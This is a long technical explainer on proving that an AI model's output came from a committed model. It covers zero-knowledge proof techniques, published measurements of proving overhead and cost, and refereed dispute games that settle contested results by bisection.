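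The prover does less work in each successive round. Li, Liang and Dong, in *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models*, describe how the prover keeps a table of the remaining terms from each matrix and halves both tables after each round by merging neighbouring entries u and v into (1 − r)u + rv. In the example, (5, 6) with r = 4 becomes −15 + 24 = 9. By their count, the rounds together take 6n − 10 multiplications and as many additions, or 24,566 of each when n is 4,096.

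Preparing the two starting tables takes longer, because the prover has to combine all the rows of A and all the columns of B. According to Qu and colleagues, the usual method takes about four field multiplications per matrix entry. For two matrices with n = 4,096, that comes to 134 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the matrix product itself. The gap in computing time is smaller, because a processor takes longer to multiply elements of a large field than 8-bit integers. Qu and colleagues replaced nearly all of the field multiplications with additions, which they could do because quantised entries are small numbers.

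This saving depends on multiplying many rows at once. If A is an n × m matrix of inputs and B is an m × k matrix of weights, computing the product takes nmk multiplications, while the prover's work grows with nm + mk. Each token supplies one row of A, so the proof adds little work when the model processes a thousand tokens at once. When it processes a single token, computing the product uses each weight only once, and the prover also has to go through every weight.

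The last step leaves a claim about one number from A, which is the output of the previous layer, so the verifier can check that claim by repeating the process on that layer. It works backwards, layer by layer, from the reply to the prompt. This is called the GKR protocol, after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. Many proof systems for deep networks use sum-check or GKR because these networks consist of layers, as Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*. Sum-check can also check the grid equations from earlier. The verifier asks for the sum of all their errors, each multiplied by a random weight, and that sum should be zero.

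### Lookup tables for everything that is not a product

Between matrix products, a network applies functions that are hard to express using only addition and multiplication in a field. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, using exponentials and division. Normalisation divides each number in a list by a measure of the numbers' typical size, which involves a square root.

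Proof systems usually handle these functions with tables. For ReLU on the integers from −2 to 2, a public table lists the pairs (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The prover then shows that every input-output pair in the run is in the table. This proof is called a lookup argument.

A popular version compares two sums of fractions. *VeriLoRA*, a system for proving the fine-tuning of language models, and Sable both use it. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover wants to show that the values 3, 1 and 3 are all in it. The prover first commits to how often it used each entry: 0, 1, 0 and 2 times. The verifier then picks a random number β, and they compare

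1/(β + 3) + 1/(β + 1) + 1/(β + 3) with 1/(β + 1) + 2/(β + 3).

The left side has one fraction for each value, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by that entry's count. The two sides are equal whatever β is. For pairs, the prover first uses another random number from the verifier to merge each pair into one number.

Suppose the prover's values are 3, 1 and 5, where 5 is not in the table. No set of counts works for every β, because no term on the right side can match 1/(β + 5). But a prover who knew in advance that β would be 1 could cheat. The left side would be 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/6 = 11/12, and the prover could claim to have used the entry 2 twice and the entry 3 once, which also gives 2/3 + 1/4 = 11/12. So the prover has to commit to the counts before it learns β.

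A very long run could let a prover cheat, because in a field based on the prime p, a fraction that appears p times adds up to zero. The prover could then use a forbidden value p times without changing the sum. The 16,384-token run of Qwen2.5-32B has about 700 billion lookups, far more than Solberg's prime. Sable splits them into groups of about a billion at most and keeps separate counts for each group.

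Softmax combines several of these methods. Suppose three scores are 0, 1 and 2 below the highest. A table of exponentials, scaled by 100 and rounded, gives 100, 37 and 14, which add up to 151. The first probability, in per cent, is 100 × 100 / 151. The prover claims that this rounds down to 66, with a remainder of 34. The proof must show that 10,000 = 151 × 66 + 34 and that the remainder is at least 0 and less than 151.

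For normalisation, the prover supplies the square root. To show that the root of 200 rounds down to 14, it proves that 200 is at least 14² = 196 and less than 15² = 225. Conditions like these are called range checks, and they are also done by lookup. For example, a number is in the range from 0 to 99 if it appears in a table of those numbers. Qu and colleagues report that earlier methods needed hundreds or thousands of relations for a single division or square root, while advice and a range check reduce this to one. Their range checks may cover more than 4 billion values, too many for an ordinary table, so they split each number into smaller pieces and look up the pieces.

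In ordinary inference, nonlinear functions and roundings are a small part of the work. With weight matrices of 4,096 rows, each output takes 4,096 multiplications, then perhaps one rounding and one ReLU. In a proof, sum-check removes most of the work for the multiplications, but every rounding and every ReLU still needs its own lookup. The Qwen2.5-32B run had about 43 million lookups and about 32 billion multiplications by weights per token. For each lookup, the prover has to commit to values and process fractions in a large field, which takes many times longer than one 8-bit multiplication on a graphics processor.

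*A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML* (Jo, 2026) shows that, in one common family of lookup arguments, the work for each lookup depends on which table entries the run uses and not on the values in them. A simple function therefore takes as much work per lookup as a complicated one, but using fewer lookups reduces the total. For example, Kang and colleagues put the rescaling and the ReLU in a single table, and Qu and colleagues merge pairs of neighbouring roundings into one.

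### Replacing the verifier's questions with hashes

So far, the verifier must send random numbers throughout the proof. A trading agent would therefore have to exchange messages live with everyone who wanted to check a bid. An outsider reading a record of the exchange would also learn little, because the two sides might have agreed on the "random" numbers beforehand.

The Fiat–Shamir method removes the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages. Whenever the protocol requires a random number, the prover hashes everything up to that point, including the commitments, the prompt and the reply, and uses the hash as the number. In the lookup example, β becomes a hash of the committed counts. The prover can't choose the counts to suit β, because changing a count changes β. The verifier recalculates all the hashes and checks the answers. The hash has to include everything the prover could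 vary, or the system is open to attack.

If a proof fails, the prover can now change a commitment slightly, get new random numbers, and try again in private. With an error of one in 2 billion per attempt, a few billion attempts would probably produce a convincing false proof. Solberg puts Sable's error at 2^−103, measured at its weakest round. Even after 2^60 (about a billion billion) attempts, the chance of success would be about one in 9 trillion. The 2^−103 figure includes the protection from a puzzle that slows each attempt by requiring about a billion hash calculations from the prover.

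The result is a file that anyone can check later without contacting the prover. If a bid is disputed, an exchange or a court can check the same file that the original counterparty received. Qu and colleagues point out that some rival methods for language models require the prover and verifier to interact during the proof and exchange gigabytes of data.

### Proving a whole reply

A language model generates one token at a time, reading the prompt and all the tokens it has already generated to produce the next one. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, a proof that treated each token's generation as a separate run would have to cover 624,750 token positions. Servers avoid repeating this work by keeping earlier results in memory, but proving that a program read the right items from memory also takes a lot of computation.

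DeepProve, a system from the company Lagrange Labs and several universities, avoids both problems by certifying that the finished sequence is correct without encoding the process of writing it (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026, *DeepProve*). A language model's prediction at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so one pass over 1,499 positions of the finished text yields the prediction for every token of the reply. The proof then has to show that each token in the reply is the one the model would choose after the text before it. If every token is, the model would have written exactly this reply.

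*VeriLLM* uses the same shortcut for verifiers that rerun parts of the model instead of checking a SNARK. The shortcut helps a SNARK further because the single pass multiplies matrices with many rows, where sum-check saves the most work. DeepProve covers all the operations in GPT-2 and in Gemma 3, a newer family of open models from Google.

If the model always picks the token with the highest score, the proof only has to show that no other token scored higher. If the model picks at random, the proof also has to show that the draw was done correctly. In the softmax example, a random number of 70 out of 100 is above the first token's 66 per cent, so it selects the second token. Sable derives these random numbers from a number the client supplies. This stops the trading agent's owner from running M twenty times on the same request and keeping whichever bid the owner prefers.

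Systems differ in how much of a reply they prove. Sable's proof covers every token, the random draws and the rule for stopping. FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, proves only one token by default. Solberg notes that FlashProve also has an option that checks every token of a reply against a looser standard, but this option does not check the random draws, and a reply that the provider cut short still passes. A counterparty therefore has to check exactly what a proof covers.

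### What the verifier has at the end

The verifier has the prompt, the reply, the proof and the published fingerprint of the weights. The proof gives two guarantees and, in some systems, a third.

Completeness means that an honest prover can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that a prover with a realistic amount of computing power has only a negligible chance (the soundness error) of getting a false claim accepted. The limit on computing power matters because the commitments rely on hash functions, and a prover who could find two inputs with the same hash could change its values after committing to them.

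The optional guarantee, zero knowledge, keeps the weights secret. The steps above don't provide it, because each opened commitment reveals a combination of the committed numbers. Sable lacks zero knowledge, so it suits open models. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights with random masks, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the provider has to make a new commitment after roughly 16 million requests.

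FlashProve's developers proved all three properties of their protocol in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly, so the software may still contain mistakes.

With a proof, nobody has to lock up a stake or watch for cheating, and the proof works equally well whether the gain from defection is 2 or 2,000. However, honest provers have to produce a proof for every result, even if nobody meant to cheat.

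The proof covers only the integer version of the model, which sometimes chooses different tokens from the original floating-point version. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, considers this a basic flaw, because providers do not normally run the integer model. An honest provider that answers with the floating-point model cannot prove its reply if the integer model would have answered differently. Song proposes checking samples of the floating-point computation within set tolerances, which gives up the exact guarantee. The trading agent's owner can keep that guarantee by publishing the fingerprint of the integer model and using that model to choose the bids.

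## What it costs to prove inference

Published figures for the resources needed to prove an inference range from roughly what it takes to run the inference to tens of thousands of times more. The figures vary partly because the systems differ and partly because people measure different things.

### What an overhead figure counts

The proving overhead m is a ratio, and reported values can be miscalculated. In *The Cost of Intelligence*, Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2026) took about 0.008 seconds to run a small network and 0.6 seconds to prove the run, and reported an overhead of about 1,000 times. The IT company noze divided the two times in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* and got 75.

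Bigger disagreements come from differences in what each number measures. Proving usually takes tens or hundreds of times longer than checking, so "a few seconds" means little unless the reader knows which of the two was timed. Checking can also be slow. In *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), it took 100 seconds to check a proof covering one token from LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. A server can generate that token in a small fraction of the time, so such a proof helps only a verifier who isn't allowed to have the weights.

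It also matters whether a proving time is for a whole run or a single token. Chen and colleagues timed ZKML, a 2024 system from the same research group, at 3,601 seconds for GPT-2, but they also give 159 seconds per token. The two figures would fit a run of about 23 tokens, so a reader who sees only one of them could misjudge the proving time by that factor.

Gailly and colleagues report DeepProve's speed in tokens per minute, excluding the time the program takes to run the quantised model and record its intermediate values. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, reran it on 512 tokens with a small Gemma 3 model. Measured the same way, the speed was 57 tokens a minute, close to the 64 its developers report for that setting. The excluded preparation took two-thirds of the total 1,615 seconds. With it included, the speed was 19 tokens a minute.

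Some timings also leave out the commitment to the weights. Kang and colleagues omitted it from the runs behind their main results, and found that hashing the weights inside the proof adds about as much work as proving the inference. The trading agent's owner can't omit the commitment, because without it nothing ties the proof to the published fingerprint of M.

Finally, the baseline can be the same model on the same machine, a well-tuned server, or a single reply generated on a chip that could handle dozens at once. These baselines can differ by a factor of 50 or more, as the calculations below show.

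### The 10 to 20 times figure

Sun and colleagues estimated that proving takes 10 to 20 times as long as inference for MobileNet and GPT-2. They based this estimate on the October 2022 paper by Kang and colleagues, which measured three sizes of MobileNet v2 on a large cloud server.

| Network | Accuracy (right answer in top five) | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 59.1% | 163 s | 0.74 s |
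| Middle | 75.7% | 1,531 s | 6.3 s |
| Largest | 79.2% | 2,458 s | 10.3 s |

The paper gives no time for running the networks without a proof, so the ratio m has to be estimated. If proving took 10 to 20 times as long as inference, the smallest network would need 8 to 16 seconds to classify one image without a proof, and the largest would need two to four minutes. But even the full-size MobileNet, which Google designed for phones, classifies an image on a phone in less than a tenth of a second. At a tenth of a second per image, m is about 1,600 for the smallest network and 25,000 for the largest. A server would be faster than a phone, so the true ratios are higher still.

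The factor of ten in the paper compares the new prover with older ones, which took at least ten times as long. It is unclear whether Sun and colleagues had that comparison in mind.

*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) measured GPT-2, which Kang and colleagues had not, using zkGPT, a much faster prover that Qu and colleagues published in 2025. On a machine with 192 cores, a proof for 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds and the model's response took 94.55 milliseconds, so m = 147.7 / 0.09455 ≈ 1,560. The 2023 figure was therefore too low by a factor of about a hundred or more for both kinds of network. Sun and colleagues used it to explain why deployed systems avoid proofs, and the higher overhead strengthens that explanation.

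The range given by Sun and colleagues looks less odd beside newer results. According to Xia and colleagues, DeepProve's developers report overhead ratios from 24 to about 1,000. The lowest published ratio for small language models has therefore nearly fallen to the range that Sun and colleagues thought had already been achieved.

### Measurements from 2022 to 2026

The next table lists the main results by date. The times are the developers' own, except those for ZKML, which Qu and colleagues measured on their own server for comparison. The figures for zkLLM (2024) and zkAgent (2026) come from the review by Xia and colleagues, except zkLLM's checking time, which *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. The Attestable and zkPyTorch rows come from a start-up's August 2026 announcement, as noze reports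 it. The 2025 paper on zkPyTorch also gives that system's figures, but doesn't describe the test machine.

| Date | System | Model and input | Hardware | Proving time | Per token | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Kang's prover | MobileNet v2, one image | CPU server | 163–2,458 s | – | 0.7–10.3 s |
| 2024 | ZKML | GPT-2 | 16-core CPU | 4,026 s | unclear | 12.1 s |
| 2024 | zkLLM | 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | A100 GPU | 803 s | 0.39 s | 2.4 s (7B) |
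| 2025 | zkPyTorch | Llama-3 8B | one CPU core | – | 150 s | not given |
| 2025 | zkGPT | GPT-2, about 32 tokens | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | 0.68 s | 0.35 s |
| 2025 | ZKTorch | LLaMA-2-7B, 1 token | 64 CPU threads, 4 TB memory | 2,646 s | 2,646 s | 100 s |
| 2026 | DeepProve | GPT-2 | CPU server | 174 tokens/min | 0.34 s | 1–3.7 s |
| 2026 | DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | CPU server | 86 tokens/min | 0.70 s | 1–3.7 s |
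| 2026 | zkAgent | GPT-2, 512 tokens | CPU server | – | 0.30 s | not given |
| 2026 | Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters, 16,000 tokens | one H100 GPU | 53 tokens/s | 0.019 s | 0.16–0.65 s |

The cleanest comparison is between ZKML and zkGPT, because Qu and colleagues ran both on one machine with the same number of threads. zkGPT cut the time to prove GPT-2 inference from 67 minutes to 22 seconds, a factor of 185. It did so by using sum-check instead of an older proof system, handling division and rounding more efficiently, and keeping more threads busy.

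For language models, ZKTorch is a step backwards in this table. Chen and colleagues wanted one prover for everything, and theirs handles 61 types of layer, including those in image and speech networks, but this generality makes proving slower. A single scan through 3D-UNet, a network for medical images, took 568,543 seconds (six and a half days) to prove and four hours to check. On GPT-2, ZKTorch needed 599 seconds, six times faster than ZKML on the same hardware but far slower than zkGPT on a smaller machine. Its 64 threads spent up to 47 hours of combined processor time on one LLaMA token, whereas zkPyTorch reports 150 seconds on one core for a slightly larger model. This thousandfold gap is hard to interpret because the zkPyTorch paper doesn't describe its setup.

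Reruns by outsiders suggest that a figure from this table could easily be off by a factor of three or four on someone else's machine. DeepProve came close to its reported speed, reaching 89 per cent of it in the test by Xia and colleagues when counted the developers' way. The results for zkLLM differ more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* gives 388 seconds to prove a run of LLaMA-2-7B with it. Xia and colleagues measured 47.8 seconds for one layer of the same model on 2,048 tokens, which comes to about 25 minutes for all 32 layers. They used a reworked release of the code, made-up weights and a slower version of the A100, which may account for part of the gap. zkGPT took 0.68 seconds per token on its developers' 16 cores and 2.3 seconds per token on the 192 cores that Sanjaya and colleagues used.

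### From seconds to dollars

The dollar costs here are machine times multiplied by assumed, round hourly prices of $10 for a 192-core server, $1.50 for an A100 and $3 for an H100. Readers with different quotes can scale the results.

zkGPT takes 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens of GPT-2 inference, which is 2,308 seconds, or 0.64 hours, per thousand tokens. At $10 an hour, the proof costs $6.41 per thousand tokens. Dividing that by m, which is 1,560 here, gives $0.004 for the inference alone.

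| | zkGPT, GPT-2 | zkLLM, LLaMA-2-7B | Attestable, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured proving time | 147.7 s for 64 tokens | 1,530 s for 2,048 tokens | 53 tokens per second |
| Proving 1,000 tokens | 2,308 s | 747 s | 18.9 s |
| Assumed price per hour | $10 | $1.50 | $3 |
| Proof per 1,000 tokens | $6.41 | $0.31 | $0.016 |
| Inference per 1,000 tokens | $0.004 | $0.001 | $0.021 |
| m | 1,560 | 249 | 0.74 |

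The zkLLM column extends the one-layer measurement by Xia and colleagues to the whole model. They found m to be 249 with 2,048 tokens and 341 with 1,024, compared with ordinary PyTorch code on the same graphics processor. For Gemma 4 31B, Divinci AI got 39.4 tokens a second from one H100 generating a single reply at a time (39.4 / 53 = 0.74).

The overhead can be below 1 because a proof of finished text can handle all positions in one pass, while generation has to go token by token and fetch all 31 billion weights from memory each time. The H100 spends most of that time waiting for data, which commercial servers avoid by answering many requests together. With a couple of dozen requests at once, one high-end card produces around a thousand tokens a second from this model. Attestable's best rate is 77 tokens a second, for four texts of 4,000 tokens each, so against a busy server m is somewhere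 above 10. The strictest baseline is the chip's arithmetic limit. Each token takes about 62 billion operations and an H100 can do about a million billion a second, so it could in theory read a prompt at 16,000 tokens a second. Against that limit, m is about 300.

The zkLLM figure has the same weakness. An m of 249 implies that ordinary code took 6 seconds to process 2,048 tokens. The calculation needs about 29 trillion operations, and an A100 can do up to 312 trillion a second, so a perfect implementation would take less than a tenth of a second, making m nearly 17,000. Real servers run at speeds somewhere between these two. The dollar row is a safer guide than m to whether a business could afford to prove its replies, because it doesn't depend on how badly someone ran the model for comparison.

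Kang and colleagues did their own cost conversion for the smallest MobileNet, this time including the commitment to the weights, and got $60.96 for 366 proofs, or about 17 cents per image. Google's image-recognition service charged $1.50 for a thousand images, so proving each answer would have cost 111 times as much as the answer itself. Kang and colleagues suggested proving only a few answers from each large batch.

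### Where the time goes

With zkGPT, Qu and colleagues cut the time to prove all of GPT-2's matrix products to 1.5 seconds on a single thread. Even with 32 threads, the whole proof took 21.8 seconds, of which the lookups for rounding and nonlinear functions took 12.1.

With longer texts, softmax takes up an even larger share of the proving time. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system that proves a model's performance on test texts of 512 tokens. With models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, softmax alone took 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time, while the multiplications by weights took 4 to 6 seconds out of 41 to 59. Softmax takes this long because of attention, the part of a language model that scores each token's relevance to every other token. OPT-1.3B, one of the models tested, has 32 attention heads, which do this scoring in parallel. In every layer they produce 32 × 512 × 512 scores,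 or 8.4 million, and each score goes through the exponential table. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of scores.

All the recorded values also have to fit in memory. In tests by Sanjaya and colleagues, zkGPT needed 240 GB of memory to prove 64 tokens of GPT-2 and 532 GB for 256 tokens, although GPT-2's weights take up only about half a gigabyte. Xia and colleagues found that memory usually determines whether a proof can run at all before it affects how long the proof takes. Moving data between devices took at most 8 per cent of the time wherever they could measure it, but one fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model would not fit on a 40 GB card and ran in five and a half minutes on an 80 GB one. DeepProve failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration they tried, partly for lack of memory and partly because of a bug.

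Commitments add computation, because the prover has to encode and hash everything it commits to. Xia and colleagues cite a case in which committing to one list of 268 million numbers and proving a value from it took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. The prover commits to the weights only once, then opens that commitment in each proof. In VeriLoRA, the fine-tuning prover, opening the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048, so the time per token was 0.18 seconds for the short text and less than 0.006 for the long one. Opening the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for the short text and 54.6 for the long one.

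The largest of these overheads varies with the system and the length of the text. For zkLLM, Xia and colleagues found that opening commitments took the biggest share on 1,024 tokens, at 36 per cent, while recomputing the intermediate values in field arithmetic took the biggest share on 2,048 tokens, at 44 per cent. A mismatch with the hardware underlies all of these overheads. AI chips get their speed from circuits that multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but many provers work with numbers of about 256 bits, which those circuits can't handle directly.

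### What brings the cost down

Proving inference adds relatively less overhead for larger models. In the tests in *zkLLMPoT*, a 104-fold increase in model size, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, raised proving time 8.3-fold, from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds. The computation needed to run a model grows about as fast as its size, so the overhead m fell by a factor of roughly 12. This fits how the proofs work, since doubling a layer's width quadruples its multiplications, which sum-check handles efficiently, but only doubles most of its lookups. The timings leave out some operations, so the exact factor may not carry over to a complete proof.

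Longer batches reduce the time per token for a similar reason, at least until attention accounts for most of the computation. In tests by Xia and colleagues, DeepProve with Gemma 3 on a graphics processor took 270 seconds for 64 tokens and 1,278 seconds for 1,024 tokens, so the time per token fell from 4.2 seconds to 1.2. An agent that places one short bid at a time gets little of this benefit unless its owner proves many bids together, which delays the proof of the first bid until the last one is placed.

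Splitting the proving work across machines shortens the wait, but the total work and its cost stay about the same. With distributed proving, Gailly and colleagues reach 1,855 tokens a minute. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so with enough machines the wait is only as long as the slowest layer takes.

Sanjaya and colleagues found a case where splitting does save money. zkGPT stops getting faster beyond 16 threads because the extra threads have to wait for access to memory, which leaves most of a 192-core machine idle. Their system, zkComposer, splits the model into groups of layers and proves each group separately. To stop a prover from changing the numbers between groups, it has the prover commit once to the values at each boundary and use the same commitment in both neighbouring proofs, so the output of one group must be the input of the next. This made proofs of GPT-2 up to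 4.83 times faster, and up to 6.84 times faster when they also divided the text. If the 6.84-fold speedup applied to the 64-token example, proving time would fall from 147.7 seconds to about 22, m to 230 and the cost to 94 cents per thousand tokens. Proving the groups one after another instead cuts peak memory by up to 8.1 times, which could let ordinary graphics cards handle larger models. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also builds proofs from reusable parts, one for each type of operation, mainly to make the proofs smaller and reduce the computation needed to check them.

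Faster hardware has helped less than one would expect from the largest reported speedups. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty designs for speeding up proofs and found only three that had been tested on a neural network, in each case an image classifier. One system for graphics processors made sum-check eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, because the other steps took as long as before. Specialised chips could be several hundred times faster than ordinary processors on general proofs, but proof systems have changed so quickly that a chip designed for one could be obsolete before it ships.

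A more promising change is to serve the integer model in the first place. The ordinary run on the chip's fast circuits would then produce the intermediate values the proof needs, so the prover would not have to compute them again. For zkLLM on long texts, that second computation accounted for the 44 per cent.

### Is there a minimum overhead?

Very little evidence suggests that the current ratios, including the 10 to 20 times figure, are fixed. Xia and colleagues made four sensible-looking improvements to zkLLM's code, which together only reduced its time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Some changes saved a second or two and others added as much. They say this sets no limit on what better software could do. zkGPT beat ZKML, which would have looked like a reasonable lower limit in 2024, by a factor of 185.

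Jo's separation principle comes closest to a real lower bound, but it applies only to the work per lookup in one family of lookup arguments. A prover can still save time by using fewer lookups. Qu and colleagues did this by merging roundings, which cut the time for their whole proof from 33.2 to 21.8 seconds.

In theory, by contrast, the overhead of proving matrix products with sum-check shrinks as layers and batches get bigger. Two kinds of work are unavoidable. Someone has to run the model once to obtain the intermediate values, and the prover has to process every value that goes into a commitment. The first adds no computation if the run that serves the customer also supplies those values. The second depends on how many values there are per multiplication, and wide models have few. An m close to 1 on a busy server would therefore be consistent with what is known about these proofs, but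 none of the measurements above are near it.

### The distance to frontier models

Among these systems, the largest models with complete proofs are Gemma 4 31B, in Attestable's tests, and Qwen2.5-32B, in Solberg's Sable, each with just over 30 billion parameters. The leading AI companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but the open-weight Kimi K2, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 30 times as many. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses only about 32 billion parameters for any one token. The computation per token is therefore close to what provers already handle. The commitment still has to cover all trillion weights, and the proof also has to show that each token went to the right sub-networks. FlashProve was built for this type of model, but by default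 it proves a single token.

Attestable's prover also accepts at most 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B can read. At 53 tokens a second, a text of that length takes about five minutes to prove. Proving a million tokens of an agent's work would take one H100 more than five hours and cost about $16, provided the owner could cut the task into pieces that fit. With DeepProve and the far smaller Gemma 3, a million tokens would take eight days on one server. According to noze, Attestable had published neither its prover's memory use nor the name of its proof system by mid-August.

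*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, describes systems such as DeepProve as early-stage infrastructure that can't yet replace ordinary high-volume serving. Attestable's figures, from two months later, suggest that this assessment is a little dated for mid-sized models but still holds for the largest ones. For the trading agent, the delay may matter more than the price. If M is a 31-billion-parameter model that writes 500 tokens before it bids, the proof would cost less than a cent but take at least nine seconds. An exchange that required a proof with every bid would therefore receive bids based on an order book at least nine seconds old.

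## Settling a dispute by recomputation

With an optimistic method, the trading agent doesn't have to wait nine seconds for a proof. It sends its bid to the exchange at once, and anyone who doubts the bid can rerun M afterwards. Suppose a rival reruns M and gets 99, although the agent bid 102. Someone then has to find out which of them is right before taking either one's stake.

A judge could run M too, but one with enough computing power to do so could have run it in the first place. A smart contract can't run M at all. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 integer matrices on the Ethereum blockchain. This would take over 3 billion gas, Ethereum's unit of computation, far more than a block of transactions may use. A single reply from a language model requires many such multiplications.

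Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, showed that the judge has to recompute very little. In their scheme, a client gives the same task to several servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, even if the client doesn't know which. They built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and tried it on commercial cloud servers. In a companion paper, *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (2011), they named the approach refereed delegation. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a weak judge with competing provers back to earlier work by Feige and colleagues, and relates it to AI debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge.

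### Halving the disagreement

A running program passes through a series of states, where a state is everything in the machine's memory at one moment. Each step applies a fixed rule that turns one state into the next. If two parties start from the same state and reach different final states, there must be a first step where their results differ. They agree on the state before that step, so the referee only has to check that step.

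Suppose the run has 2^20 (1,048,576) steps and the agent's version goes wrong at step 700,000. Both parties commit to their states by hashing them. The referee asks each for the hash of its state halfway through. If the two hashes match, the disagreement starts in the second half, and if they differ, it starts in the first. The referee then repeats this on the half where the disagreement starts.

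| Round | State compared | Hashes | Disagreement starts between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | match | 524,288 and 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | differ | 524,288 and 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | match | 655,360 and 786,432 |
| 4 | 720,896 | differ | 655,360 and 720,896 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | match | 699,999 and 700,000 |

After 20 rounds a single step is left. A run of a trillion steps would take 40 rounds.

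The referee now carries out step 700,000 itself, starting from the state that both parties accept. It needs only the parts of that state that the instruction reads or changes. In opML, these are a few 32-byte cells of the simulated computer's memory, which is a Merkle tree with 27 levels. A party sends those cells, with 27 hashes for each. The referee checks them against the agreed root, carries out the instruction and calculates the new root. Whoever claimed a different root loses.

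The agent gains nothing by also lying about the states in between. The rival's hashes are all correct, so the disputed stretch always begins with a correct state and ends with a wrong claim by the agent. Whichever states the agent lies about, the search ends at a step where the agent claims that a correct state leads to a wrong one. Refusing to answer doesn't help either, because each move has a deadline and a party that misses one loses.

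The guarantee fails if nobody in the dispute is honest, because the referee rejects every result but one and accepts a wrong answer. With more than two parties, the referee can search for disagreements repeatedly. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a version, proposed by Canetti and colleagues, in which the referee finds the first step where the remaining parties disagree, eliminates those who got it wrong, and repeats the process until everyone left agrees.

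### From instructions to operators

Neural networks are too big for the simplest form of this game. Both parties would have to run the network on the referee's simulated computer, one instruction at a time and without a GPU. The simulated computer in opML also has only 4 GB of memory, while the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model takes about 26 GB.

Conway and colleagues at the company Hyper Oracle therefore have the parties play the game twice. In the first game, the parties search for the first operator they disagree on. Operators are the matrix products and other functions that make up the network, and both parties can compute them at full speed on their own hardware. The parties then translate only the disputed operator into instructions and play the second game on those. The simulated computer loads data only when an instruction needs it.

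Suppose a network has 1,024 operators of about a billion (2^30) instructions each. A single game would take 40 rounds, and the two games together take the same number (10 + 30). But with two games, the parties run only a thousandth of the work on the slow simulated computer, and they have to record about a billion states instead of a trillion. Conway and colleagues say normal hardware is tens to hundreds of times faster than the simulated computer. They report that opML can run the LLaMA model on a PC with 32 GB of memory but give no measured times for a dispute.

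*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system from the company Gensyn, adapts the method to training, which consists of many steps that each adjust all the weights. Hashing the full state of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 15 seconds, so doing it after every step would add a lot of time to training. Trainers therefore save occasional checkpoints and add more closely spaced ones only if there is a dispute.

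Suppose a training run has 8,000 steps and each trainer saves 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee finds the first checkpoint that differs, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The trainers rerun those steps, saving every twentieth state. They then rerun the 20 steps still in dispute, saving every state. Each trainer has then repeated 420 steps, or 5.25 per cent of the run. With 100 checkpoints at each level, the repeated share falls to about 1 per cent, but storing the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model takes a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

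Next, the trainers list every operator in the disputed step, along with hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry that differs. If the entries name different operators, the referee checks the published model. If they give different inputs, it checks where each input came from. The referee has to compute something only if the inputs match and the outputs differ, and then it recomputes just one operator. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Disputes about inference work the same way. In Verde, however, at least two providers always do the whole task, so the client pays for it twice even if they agree.

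Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) measured complete disputes in *TAO*, a system for networks that run on ordinary floating-point hardware. They tested four models, including the language model Qwen3-8B and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each dispute took 11 to 13 rounds of halving, during which the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of a single model run. Cutting the network into more pieces per round shortens the dispute. For BERT-large, an older language model, disputes took about 11 rounds with two pieces and about 3 with twelve.

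Each of these disputes used about 2 million gas, and posting a result used about 226,000 even if nobody disputed it. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of about 0.4 cents for an amount of gas similar to the second figure, on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. At that rate, a full dispute costs about 3 cents in fees.

### The challenge window

The challenge window has to be long enough for someone to notice a bad result, rerun the model and record a challenge on the blockchain, even if others try to block it. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives seven days as the typical window.

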